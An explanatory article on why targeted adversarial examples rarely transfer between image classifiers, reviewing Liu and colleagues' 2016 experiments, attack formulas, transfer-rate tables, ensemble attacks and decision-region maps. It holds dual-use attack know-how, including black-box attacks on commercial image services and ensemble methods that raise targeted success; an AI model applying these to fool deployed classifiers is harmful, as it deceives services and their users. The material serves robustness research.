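# Why targeted adversarial examples rarely transfer between image classifiers

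## Adversarial examples and transfer before 2016

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-studied case, the input is a photograph. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but a neural network that identified the object correctly in the original gets it wrong in the altered version. Making such a picture normally requires access to the network's internals, but the picture often fools other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer.

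An attacker may want the other network only to be wrong, or to give one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a truck. In late 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* that, on a large collection of photographs, adversarial examples often made other networks wrong but almost never made them give the attacker's chosen label. This was not an obvious result, given what researchers believed about transfer at the time.

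### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label from a fixed list. Two datasets come up often, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST contains grey 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with ten labels. ImageNet is a large set of colour photographs, and the usual version has 1,000 labels. The classifier receives an image as a row of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has three colour values per pixel, so it is represented by N = 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255 in steps loosely called grey levels.

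The network's last layer produces one raw score per label, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This keeps the order of the scores, so the label with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier returns that label.

Each image is a point in a space with N dimensions. The decision region of "truck" contains all the points that the network labels "truck". A decision boundary is the surface between two such regions, where the two highest logits tie. An adversarial example is a point close to x but on the far side of a boundary.

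Attackers find adversarial examples with the same calculus that trains the network. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability p_y. The training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each value in the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this gradient has 150,528 numbers, one per colour value, and the sign of each shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss.

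### Untargeted and targeted examples

Suppose the network gets the original right, f(x) = y. In the definitions of Liu and colleagues, an untargeted adversarial example x′ satisfies

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ B,

where d is some measure of the distance between the two images and B is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. A targeted adversarial example satisfies

f(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ B,

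where t is the target label, a wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. The untargeted attack has to leave one decision region and may end up anywhere else. The targeted attack has to arrive in one particular region. On ImageNet 999 labels count as success for the first and exactly one for the second.

The basic recipe for a targeted attack on a single network is short. Start from x, compute the gradient of −log p_t, and shift every value a little in the direction that lowers it. Cut back whatever has gone outside the budget or outside the 0–255 range, then repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write one round as

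x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₙ, t)) ),

with J the loss and α the step size. For an untargeted attack, put y in place of t and change the minus to a plus. A cheaper version takes a single step of the full size ε. It is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

It is easy to make a network give an image a chosen label when the attack uses that network's own gradients. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the first paper on the subject, showed assorted photographs that the ImageNet network AlexNet all labelled as an ostrich after changes too small to see. Targeted attacks become difficult only when the altered image is given to a second network.

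### Source model, victim model and the two rates

The source model, which many papers call a surrogate, is the network whose gradients the attacker uses to make adversarial images. The victim model is a different network that classifies those images but is not used to make them. The untargeted transfer rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim model misclassifies. The targeted transfer rate, which Liu and colleagues call the matching rate, is the share to which it gives the target label t. For untargeted images, they report the victim's accuracy on them instead, so a low number means good transfer.

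Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on the same images the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate, but it can be far lower. If a victim model misclassified 80% of the images and its errors were spread evenly over 999 wrong labels, it would output the target label about 0.08% of the time. Real errors are not spread evenly, so this figure is only a reference point. On MNIST, which has nine wrong digits for each image, the same calculation gives almost 9%. A targeted success with ten labels is therefore weaker evidence than one with 1,000 that something specific to the target transferred.

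Papers calculate transfer rates differently. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, report the fraction of images that fool the victim model out of those that already fooled the source model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide by all the images. The two rates agree when the attack fools the source model nearly every time, but a one-step attack can fail to fool it on a third of the images. Originals that the victim model already gets wrong would also count as untargeted successes, even though the attack didn't cause the error. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using only photographs that all their networks classified correctly.

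Both rates depend only on the victim model's top prediction. Gu and colleagues describe a finer measure, the rank of the target label among the victim's outputs. This measure distinguishes a target label ranked second from one ranked nine-hundredth, while the targeted transfer rate counts both as failures.

### How large is the change?

Any transfer rate depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Kurakin and colleagues found that the rate rose with the perturbation size for every method they tried. Three measures of perturbation size are common.

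The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes. It grows with the number of pixels, so values for small and large images do not compare directly. The root mean square deviation (RMSD), which Liu and colleagues used, removes that dependence by averaging before taking the root:

RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

The root-mean-square change is the L2 distance divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values changed. Its usual limit today is 16/255, meaning 16 grey levels out of 255. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues apply this limit to 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

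A limit on the maximum change also limits the RMSD. If no pixel value changes by more than 16, the squared changes average at most 256, so the RMSD is at most 16. It equals 16 only if every value changes by the full 16. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, an RMSD of 16 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 6,200 grey levels, or about 24 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

An image with an RMSD of 16 can still contain individual values that change by more than 16 levels. For example, 0.4% of the values could change from 0 to 255 while the rest stay the same. This matters when comparing older results with newer ones, because the images in the main tests of Liu and colleagues had an RMSD of around 23, and an image within a 16-level budget cannot have an RMSD above 16.

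| Measure | What it limits | What a maximum change of 16 implies (224 × 224, colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change (L∞) | The largest single change | 16, or 16/255 = 0.063 on a 0–1 scale |
| RMSD | The typical change per value | At most 16 |
| L2 | The total length of the change | At most about 6,200, or 24.3 on a 0–1 scale |

MNIST experiments generally allowed larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a maximum change of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, about 64 grey levels. They argued that an MNIST pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that a person can still read the digit easily after such a change. Carlini and Wagner, who define the standard distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), add that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

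### What researchers believed about transfer

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to report transfer, which surprised them because they had expected the exact perturbation that fools a network to be a chance result of one training run. On MNIST, they changed images just enough that one model misclassified all of them, then tested them on five other models. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of models.

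In a second test, they split the training data in half and trained networks on each half. Adversarial images made using a network trained on one half caused only 5.9% errors on a network with the same architecture trained on the other half, which had an error rate of 2.1% on unaltered digits. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an RMSD of about 0.06 to 0.1 (on a 0–1 scale), the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size gave 2.7%. The direction of the perturbations seems to have transferred even when they were too small to cause many errors.

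Their attack was targeted, since it looked for the nearest image that the source model would give a chosen label. But on the other networks, they counted any misclassification, whether or not it matched the chosen label. This remained the norm for the next three years.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals, so that each is extremely improbable but one is always nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it did not explain why two networks would share the same improbable points. They started instead from a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, η = ε·sign(w) raises the score most, by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For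 a fixed ε, this change grows with n. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so with weights of similar size the same ε moves the score 192 times as far. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because their designers choose forms that are easy to train. In their account, a perturbation works if it is large enough and points roughly in the direction that increases the loss. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, close to those of a linear classifier fitted to the same data. The directions that increase the loss are therefore also similar, so a perturbation made for one network can transfer to another.

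The linear explanation also predicts that different networks will tend to give the same wrong label. If two networks are both close to the same linear classifier, a perturbation that raises the score of "8" in one should raise it in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with adversarial images made on a deep network. When that network and a shallow linear classifier both made an error, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Agreement was 54.3% with a radial basis function network, which is deliberately non-linear and has units that respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour explained a significant share of the shared errors. Still, anyone who accepted the linear explanation in 2015 had reason to expect that a label chosen by the attacker would often transfer.

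There is some doubt about how much we can conclude from the 84.6%. Two models can agree on one of the nine wrong digits simply because both tend to output the same few digits when they misclassify, and MNIST models do have such tendencies. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) found that as they enlarged the perturbation, the network under attack came to label most images as 4s or 8s, whatever the original digit.

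"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes how to attack a network over the internet without knowing its internals. The researchers trained a substitute network on labels that the remote service returned, made adversarial images on the substitute and sent them to the service. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

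A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), measured transfer between different kinds of model on MNIST. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial images made on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant to images made on other kinds of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. These results strengthened the impression that transfer was general and robust, but they all measured untargeted transfer on small datasets.

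In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested whether the target label transferred between two MNIST networks, each trained on half the training data. Their attack keeps changing the image until the target label's logit on the source model exceeds every other logit by a margin κ. When κ was near zero, so that the image had only just crossed the decision boundary, the transfer rate was low. It rose steadily as they raised κ to about 20, then levelled off near 100%. A chosen label could therefore transfer between two very similar networks classifying ten digits, if the attacker used a large enough margin.

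Kurakin and colleagues made targeted images in repeated steps on ImageNet networks of the Inception family. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 and always aimed for the source model's least likely label. Of the images that fooled the source model, only 9% to 15% also fooled a second Inception network, compared with 47% to 59% for the simpler fast gradient sign method. They guessed that repeated steps overfit the image to the source model's particular weights. But they counted any wrong label as fooling a network, and they did not report how often the second network gave the target label.

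## The 2016 experiment: other models were fooled but did not give the target label

Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues counted how often a second ImageNet network gave an image the label that the attacker had chosen.

The experiment used five networks that other groups had already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share one design and differ mainly in their number of layers, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. Accuracy on ordinary validation photographs ranged from 68.3% (VGG-16) to 74.6% (ResNet-152), so none was much weaker than the rest.

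For the test set, Liu and colleagues picked 100 validation photographs at random from those that all five networks classified correctly. They chose a target label for each photograph by hand so that its meaning was far from that of the true label. For example, the target label was "jacamar" (a tropical bird) for a photograph of a broom, "hamster" for broccoli, and "kite" for a French bulldog.

Every test uses the same 100 photographs, so each photograph counts for one percentage point, and one unusually easy photograph could add a point to many results. If the true rate were 3%, a test would still give a result of 0% about one time in twenty, so small differences between low rates mean little here.

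### How they made the images

The attack treats the altered image x′ as the unknown in a minimisation problem. With p_y and p_t again standing for the source model's probabilities of the correct label and the target label, the untargeted attack looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · d(x, x′) − log(1 − p_y(x′)),

and the targeted attack for the x′ that minimises

λ · d(x, x′) − log p_t(x′).

The distortion d is measured as RMSD, and λ sets its weight. In the untargeted formula, the second term is very large when the source model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it shrinks to zero as p_y does. In the targeted formula, it shrinks to zero as p_t approaches 1. The source model is the only network in either formula, and both formulas level off once the attack thoroughly fools it. At p_t = 0.99 the targeted penalty is only about 0.01, so making the image a more convincing example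 of t barely reduces it.

Liu and colleagues started from the original photograph and ran 100 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step separately for each pixel value. By then the loss had stopped falling. They set no fixed limit on the distortion, which depended mostly on the learning rate, the setting that controls the step size. A learning rate of 4 gave average distortions between 22.5 and 23.8.

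Liu and colleagues wanted changes this large because smaller ones rarely transferred. With a learning rate of 0.125, the average distortion was only about 1.3. These untargeted images always fooled their source model, but the other networks still classified 92% of them correctly on average. They also tried a formula that penalises any departure from a chosen distortion, and in preliminary tests its images transferred about equally well.

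### The two transfer rates side by side

Each column of the following table is a victim model. Each cell lists the untargeted transfer rate followed by the targeted transfer rate, both in percent.

| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
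| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | 100 / 100 |

On the diagonal, the source and victim are the same network, and both attacks always succeeded. Across the other twenty cells, the victim models misclassified an average of about 80% of the untargeted images and gave the target label to an average of about 1.6% of the targeted ones. The lowest misclassification rate for untargeted images in any of these cells was 61%, and the highest target-label rate for targeted images was 4%.

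A high untargeted rate did not imply a high targeted rate. Images made using VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time, the highest untargeted rate in the table, but GoogLeNet gave the target label only once. The highest targeted rate was from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, where the untargeted rate was slightly below average. Pairs of ResNets had a mean targeted rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.1% for the other pairs. On 100 photographs, that is a difference of one or two images, but the networks' top five labels show the same pattern. At least one trait that the three ResNets share probably helps target labels transfer.

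When an untargeted image fooled two networks, they sometimes gave it the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues call this the same mistake effect, and they measured it on the images made with VGG-16. Of the images that both networks in a pair misclassified, the share given the same wrong label ranged from 12.8% (ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet) to 40% (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). For pairs that included VGG-16, it was 17% to 23%.

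In the untargeted test, each of those four victim models repeated VGG-16's wrong label on 15 to 19 of the 100 images. In the targeted test, each gave the target label on only one or two. So a specific wrong label can transfer from one ImageNet network to another, and it did so roughly ten times as often when the attack could use whichever wrong label was easiest to reach. For the targeted test, people had selected labels in advance for being unlike the original.

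Some of the agreement comes from labels that the networks overuse on altered images. VGG-16 gave the label "jigsaw puzzle" to 15% of these images, and ResNet-50 gave it to 12%. If they used the label independently, both would give it to the same image about 2% of the time, but they gave the same wrong label to 19% of the images. "Jigsaw puzzle" could account for much more than 2% only if both networks tended to use it on the same images, which would itself need explaining.

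### Was the attack too weak, or the test too strict?

Several duller explanations for the 1.6% are possible, and the appendix to the 2016 paper contains tests that bear on most of them.

Increasing the distortion by a third made no measurable difference to targeted transfer, so the attack probably didn't fail because the change was too small. Liu and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with a larger learning rate, which raised the average distortion to about 31. The source models gave the target label to 97% to 99% of the images, but the victim models gave it to 1.5% on average, with a maximum of 5%. Untargeted transfer, by contrast, had risen from about 8% to 80% as distortion increased from 1.3 to 23.

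Another possible explanation is that the target label came close to winning. To check this, Liu and colleagues counted an image as a success if the target was among the victim model's five highest-scoring labels. The average rate at the original distortion rose only to 4.4%, so for most images the target label was not close to winning. ResNet pairs averaged 8.5% and the rest 2.6%. The highest rate for any pair was 10% according to the paper's text, but its appendix lists one pair at 11%.

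Random noise of this size fooled the victims much less often than the adversarial changes did, which suggests that the 80% error rate was not due to the size of the disturbance alone. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the same photographs, with 100 random draws for each. At a distortion of 23.6, the five networks were still right between 67% and 86% of the time. The noise caused errors on about 23% of the images on average, compared with 80% for the adversarial changes. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive to noise, which may partly explain why it was also the easiest victim to fool in the untargeted tests.

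Untargeted images made with a single step along the gradient transferred about as well as those made with 100 iterations of Adam, and the other models misclassified 82% of them. But a targeted step of the same size almost always failed, even on the source model. Each of the five networks gave the target label to just one of the 100 images made with its own gradient, and longer steps did not help.

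Liu and colleagues explain that a one-step attack can only reach points on a straight line from the original photograph, and such a line passes through the decision regions of few labels. In a plane they plotted around one photograph, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region, because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to change direction towards one particular region, which takes repeated steps.

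These failures also provide a rough baseline. Averaged over all combinations of source and victim, the one-step images received their target label about 0.7% of the time. ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 gave the target label to one or two images regardless of which network supplied the gradient, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 mostly gave it to none. A single photograph with an easy target could explain much of this pattern, though Liu and colleagues do not report which images succeeded. The full attack's rate of 1.6% is only about one percentage point above this baseline.

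### What a targeted image does on a victim model

The two averages come from different sets of images. The victim misclassified 80% of the images made only to avoid the correct label, and it gave the target label for 1.6% of the targeted images. For targeted images on the other four ImageNet networks, Liu and colleagues report how often the victim gave the target label, but not how often it gave some other wrong label. When the victim did not give the target label, it may have made a different mistake or recognised the original object.

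Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, and counted wrong labels separately from labels close to the target. They did not know the service's design or training data. Clarifai uses its own vocabulary instead of the ImageNet labels, so they judged its answers by eye. Of the 100 targeted images made with VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true one, and 2% received labels close to the target. Most of the images that fooled Clarifai therefore did not produce the target label, and a large minority of the 100 still received broadly correct labels.

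"Close to the target" was a loose standard. When Liu and colleagues altered an image of a broom towards "jacamar", the service's answers included "feather" and "bird" but no specific kind of bird. For a holster altered towards "ground beetle", the answers included "insect", "antenna" and "shell". Neither set of answers would have counted as a match for the target on ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels.

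Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) later made the missing measurement for ordinary ImageNet networks in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. They gave each photograph a random target label, used one source model at a time, and recorded how often the victim model was wrong and how often it gave the target label. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels and kept only photographs that both models had classified correctly.

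A plain attack that changed the image in repeated small steps made the victim models misclassify 20% to 23% of the targeted images and give the target label to 0.3% to 0.6%. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stronger version that uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the previous steps. Against this version, the victim models misclassified 44% to 49% of the images and gave the target label to 1.3% to 2.9%.

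The victim model still classified these images correctly in at least half of the cases. This suggests that a targeted image fools another network considerably less often than the 80% figure implies. The changes in these images were smaller than in 2016, however, so the error rates are not directly comparable.

The perturbation seems to push the victim slightly towards the target, though very rarely far enough to produce the target label. Among the images that fooled the victim under the momentum attack, between 3% and 7% received that label, compared with the 0.1% expected if errors were spread evenly across all labels. Some labels are overused in errors, but this should roughly average out because the targets were random.

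*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested four commercial cloud services and presents its results as evidence that targeted transfer can succeed in practice, which seems to contradict the 2016 result. The average matching rates were 10.0% for Google, 9.7% for Alibaba, 3.8% for Amazon and 2.9% for Baidu. But the study defined the target as whatever label the source model gave the altered image, even when the attack was untargeted, and its source models chose among only ten labels. The rates are closer to a measure of how often models make the same mistake than to a test with a label fixed beforehand.

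Mao and colleagues' matching rate also does not require the service to be fooled. Cloud services return several labels for each image, and these can include both the true label and the target, so Alibaba's matching rate (9.7%) could exceed its misclassification rate (6.4%). Mao and colleagues also found that targeted attacks did worse than untargeted ones on both measures. Their data fit the 2016 comparison, in which the wrong labels that untargeted attacks happened to produce on VGG-16 transferred far more often than labels chosen in advance.

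### Attacking four models at once

Liu and colleagues then tried to make target labels transfer. They reasoned that an image which several networks already assign to the target is more likely to get the same label from a network outside the group. So they optimised each image against four of the five networks and kept the fifth as the victim model. The ensemble attack minimises

− log( Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ,t(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′),

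where pᵢ,t is the probability that source model i gives the target label, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. With four source models, each weight was 1/4. The logarithm thus applies to the average probability of the target across the ensemble.

The following table compares the results for each victim model. The single-source columns average over the four other networks, used one at a time.

| Victim model | One source, distortion 23 | One source, distortion 31 | Four sources, distortion 30–31 | Four sources, target in top five |
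|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 11% | 32% |

With four source models, the unseen fifth network gave the target label to 32% of the images on average. The lowest result, 11 of 100 images on GoogLeNet, was still more than twice the best single-source result for any pair. The top-five results increased even more. The target was usually far from the top of the victim's list with one source model, but with four it was in the top five for most images on every victim except GoogLeNet.

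The attack did not always work even on the networks in the ensemble. VGG-16 gave the target label to at least 97% of the images whenever it was a member, but the other members did so for between 63% and 90%. This can happen because the loss depends on the average probability that the networks give the target. If three networks give it a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth network would reduce the loss very little. Dong and colleagues later found that averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities.

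Using four source models was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues computed one-step targeted attacks on the ensembles, at a distortion of about 31, networks inside and outside the ensemble gave the target label to no more than 1% of the images. At that distortion, repeated optimisation produced the target label for 1.5% of images with one source model and 32% with four.

The ensemble improved untargeted transfer as well, with less distortion. At about 17, the unseen network misclassified between 94% and 100% of the images.

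On Clarifai, 76% of the targeted images made with an ensemble without ResNet-152 received labels unrelated to the true one, compared with 57% of those made with VGG-16 alone. This modest increase could partly reflect the larger distortion of the ensemble images. The share with labels close to the target rose ninefold, from 2% to 18%. Among the images that misled Clarifai, that share rose from roughly one in thirty to one in four.

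### What follows from the ensemble's success

The low single-source rates have two possible explanations. The networks' regions for the target label might not overlap near the original photograph, in which case no attack could succeed. Or they might overlap, but the attack on one network produces an image in a part of its region that the others do not share. If two networks both assign the target label to an image near the photograph, their regions overlap there, which rules out the first explanation for that photograph and that pair of networks.

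Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble that included VGG-16 but not ResNet-50. VGG-16 gave the target label to 99 of the 100 resulting images and ResNet-50 gave it to 46, so at least 45 images received it from both. The average distortion was about 30. When Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 alone at a slightly larger distortion, ResNet-50 gave the target label to 2 images. So for nearly half of the photographs, there was an altered image that both models gave the target label, but optimising on VGG-16 alone almost never found it.

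Any image that VGG-16 confidently assigns to the target satisfies the single-source formula equally well, so the formula does not favor images that transfer. If other models share only a small part of VGG-16's target region, most of the images that satisfy the formula will lie outside that part. The other three networks in the ensemble happen to exclude many images that ResNet-50 would not assign to the target either.

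This argument shows that shared images exist for many photographs, but not that they exist for all of them or that an attacker with a single network could find them. It also does not establish how much of each region the networks share. Three differences between the ensemble test and the single-source test could have produced the improvement on their own.

The first is distortion, which was about 30 for the ensemble and 23 in the main single-source test. The repeated test at 31 largely addresses this, since the larger change did not improve targeted transfer for images made from one source model. It is still uncertain whether images that get the target label from several models also exist closer to the original, because Liu and colleagues report no targeted ensemble results at 23. Later work suggests that they likely do. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues,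 2024) used ensembles of up to 64 source models with a maximum change of 8 grey levels, and targeted success still rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of models.

Whenever a ResNet was the victim, the other two ResNets were in the ensemble, so half of the source models had nearly the same design as the victim. The ResNets' rates of 38%, 43% and 46% could therefore partly reflect transfer between similar models. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no such similar models among their sources, and their rates were lower, at 24% and 11%. But at the same distortion, the single-source averages for these two victims were 1.8% and 0.5%, so the ensemble still increased the rates more than tenfold.

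GoogLeNet gave the target label to 11 of the 100 images and VGG-16 gave it to 99, so at least 10 were in both models' target regions. Attacking VGG-16 alone had produced one such image. The ResNet rates are probably the highest because those networks are related, but that cannot explain why the other two rates rose at all. Transfer between different architectures has remained difficult. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe a targeted attack that always succeeds on its source model but still transfers poorly to other architectures.

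The amount of optimisation also differed. In the main single-source test, each iteration made one Adam update with a learning rate of 4. The ensemble attack computed a separate update for each of its four networks with a learning rate of 8, then added all four to the image. Since Adam moves a value by roughly the learning rate at most, a pixel value could shift by about 32 in one iteration instead of 4. The single-source test at distortion 31 also used a larger learning rate but did no better, which is evidence against step size as the main cause. However, that test still made only one update per iteration for 100 iterations, and its loss was almost zero once the source model confidently gave the target label.

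The 2016 data could not show how well a better attack on a single network would transfer. Later work found that it could transfer quite well between some pairs of networks. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), an attack using only ResNet-50 and the same cross-entropy loss made DenseNet-121 give a random target label for 44.9% of the images, but succeeded on Inception-v3 for only 3.9%.

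## What the decision regions showed, 2016 to 2018

The ensemble results imply that different networks' regions for a target label overlap near many photographs, but they don't show the regions' shapes. Liu and colleagues tried to see these shapes by plotting the label each network gives at each point on flat slices through the space of images.

### How to draw a slice

Nobody can draw a space with 150,528 dimensions, but a plane through one photograph in that space is easy to draw. Choose two directions δ₁ and δ₂, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every pair of numbers (u, v) then gives an image

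x + u·δ₁ + v·δ₂,

with the original photograph at (0, 0). Classify a grid of these images, colour each grid point by its label, and the result is a map of the network's decision regions where the plane cuts through them. Every network can classify the same grid, so their maps are directly comparable.

For their first plane, Liu and colleagues used a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as δ₁ and a random direction as δ₂. The horizontal axis is therefore the direction in which a one-step attack on VGG-16 moves the image. The vertical axis shows the effect of a random change of the same size.

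### Similar boundaries, different neighbours

On all five maps, the region for "anemone fish" is a patch around the centre, and the five outlines lie close together. The patches are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. An attacker who follows the gradient well past the edge of VGG-16's patch is therefore likely to have left the other four patches too, which is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed on all five models.

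The boundaries are less simple than this suggests. Moving backwards along the gradient should make VGG-16 more certain of the right label, but in that direction too the image leaves the patch much sooner than along the random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing as the image moves, because the networks are non-linear, so the direction computed at the photograph is soon out of date. In a different test, they moved an image along VGG-16's gradient, and ResNet-152's answer went from right to wrong and back more than once before staying wrong.

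VGG-16's patch also has a small hole close to the photograph, where the labels are wrong. The other maps have no such hole, so an image that lands in it fools only VGG-16. This may partly explain why images with very small changes always fooled their source model but seldom fooled the others.

The labels outside the "anemone fish" patch matter more for targeted attacks. The patch's boundaries on this plane were similar across the networks, and along VGG-16's gradient the first wrong label was "orange" on all three ResNets. Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. This is a problem for a targeted attacker, because changes small enough to stay near the boundary rarely transfer at all, and larger ones reach the area where the labels differ.

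The same maps contain few labels, which helps explain why one-step targeted attacks failed. ResNet-50 gave 9 different labels on the plane, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gave 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet gave 21 each. Images with the missing labels exist near the photograph in other directions, since the repeated attack reached the target label on its source model for all 100 photographs.

### A target region on an unseen network

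The second plane passes through the same photograph. This time δ₁ points from the photograph to a targeted image that the ensemble attack made using every network except ResNet-101, and δ₂ is again random. Liu and colleagues outlined the region where each network gives the target label.

The regions for the target label have closely matching outlines in the four source models. ResNet-101 also has a region for this label, with nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. An image near the shared centre gets the target label from all five networks, but one closer to the edge of the larger regions gets it only from the four source models.

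This picture is consistent with ResNet-101 assigning the target label to 43 of the 100 ensemble images. It also shows how an attack on one source model could stop in a part of that model's target region that lies outside the victim model's target region.

That explanation is still a guess, because Liu and colleagues drew no such map for an attack on a single source model. In that case, the victim model's target region might be small, off to one side, or missing from the plane.

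Both planes pass through the same photograph, and each uses one random direction out of a vast number. Two regions that look separate on a plane may connect outside it, and a region that looks small may be large in the dimensions the plane leaves out. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize earlier work in general for examining one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time. The planes illustrate what can happen, but the transfer rates on 100 photographs are much better evidence of how often it happens.

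### A three-class example

Two networks can agree closely about the true label's boundary and still disagree almost completely about the target. Suppose two networks with three labels both give a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 3 for frog. An attacker alters the photograph so that one of them, the source model, will classify it as a dog.

| | Cat (true) | Dog (target) | Frog | Answer |
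|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, original photograph | 5 | 3 | 3 | Cat |
| Source model, altered photograph | 2 | 5 | 3 | Dog |
| Victim model, altered photograph | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Frog |

The attack partly transferred. The victim's cat score fell almost as far as the source's did, and its dog score rose above its cat score, but its frog score rose more. The attack kept the frog score at 3 on the source model, but it was computed without information about how the same pixels would affect the victim's frog score. The same image therefore counts as a successful untargeted attack and a failed targeted one.

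If the victim's logits keep moving at the same rates, enlarging the change never makes it classify the image as a dog. Doubling the change gives 0 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 5.0 for frog, so frog's lead over dog grows from 0.7 to 1.4. The victim stops classifying the image as a cat at about 57% of the original change. Real logits do not move in straight lines for long, but in the 2016 results, extra distortion also helped untargeted transfer and did not help the target label transfer.

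In general, with y the true label and t the target, the victim model is fooled when

zⱼ > z_y for at least one label j ≠ y,

and gives the target label only when

z_t > zⱼ for every label j ≠ t.

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the target label scores higher than all 999 others. Most of those others may be easy to outscore, because most labels have low scores on any given photograph. But the targeted attack fails if even one other label scores higher than the target, and the labels with high scores can differ between networks.

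Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, found the same asymmetry while proving a theorem about linear classifiers with several labels. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum per label and chooses the label with the largest sum. They proved that, for a given set of images and each label k, there is one direction that leads every image of class k in the set out of class k on every such classifier that labels the set correctly.

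The direction comes from the widest-margin plane separating the images of k from those of some other label l. The vector w* is perpendicular to this plane and points towards k. It is a weighted sum of the images of k minus a weighted sum of the images of l, with equal total weight on each side. Any classifier in the collection scores k above l on the first group and below l on the second, so its lead of k over l must shrink along −w*. Far enough in that direction, l overtakes k on every classifier in the collection.

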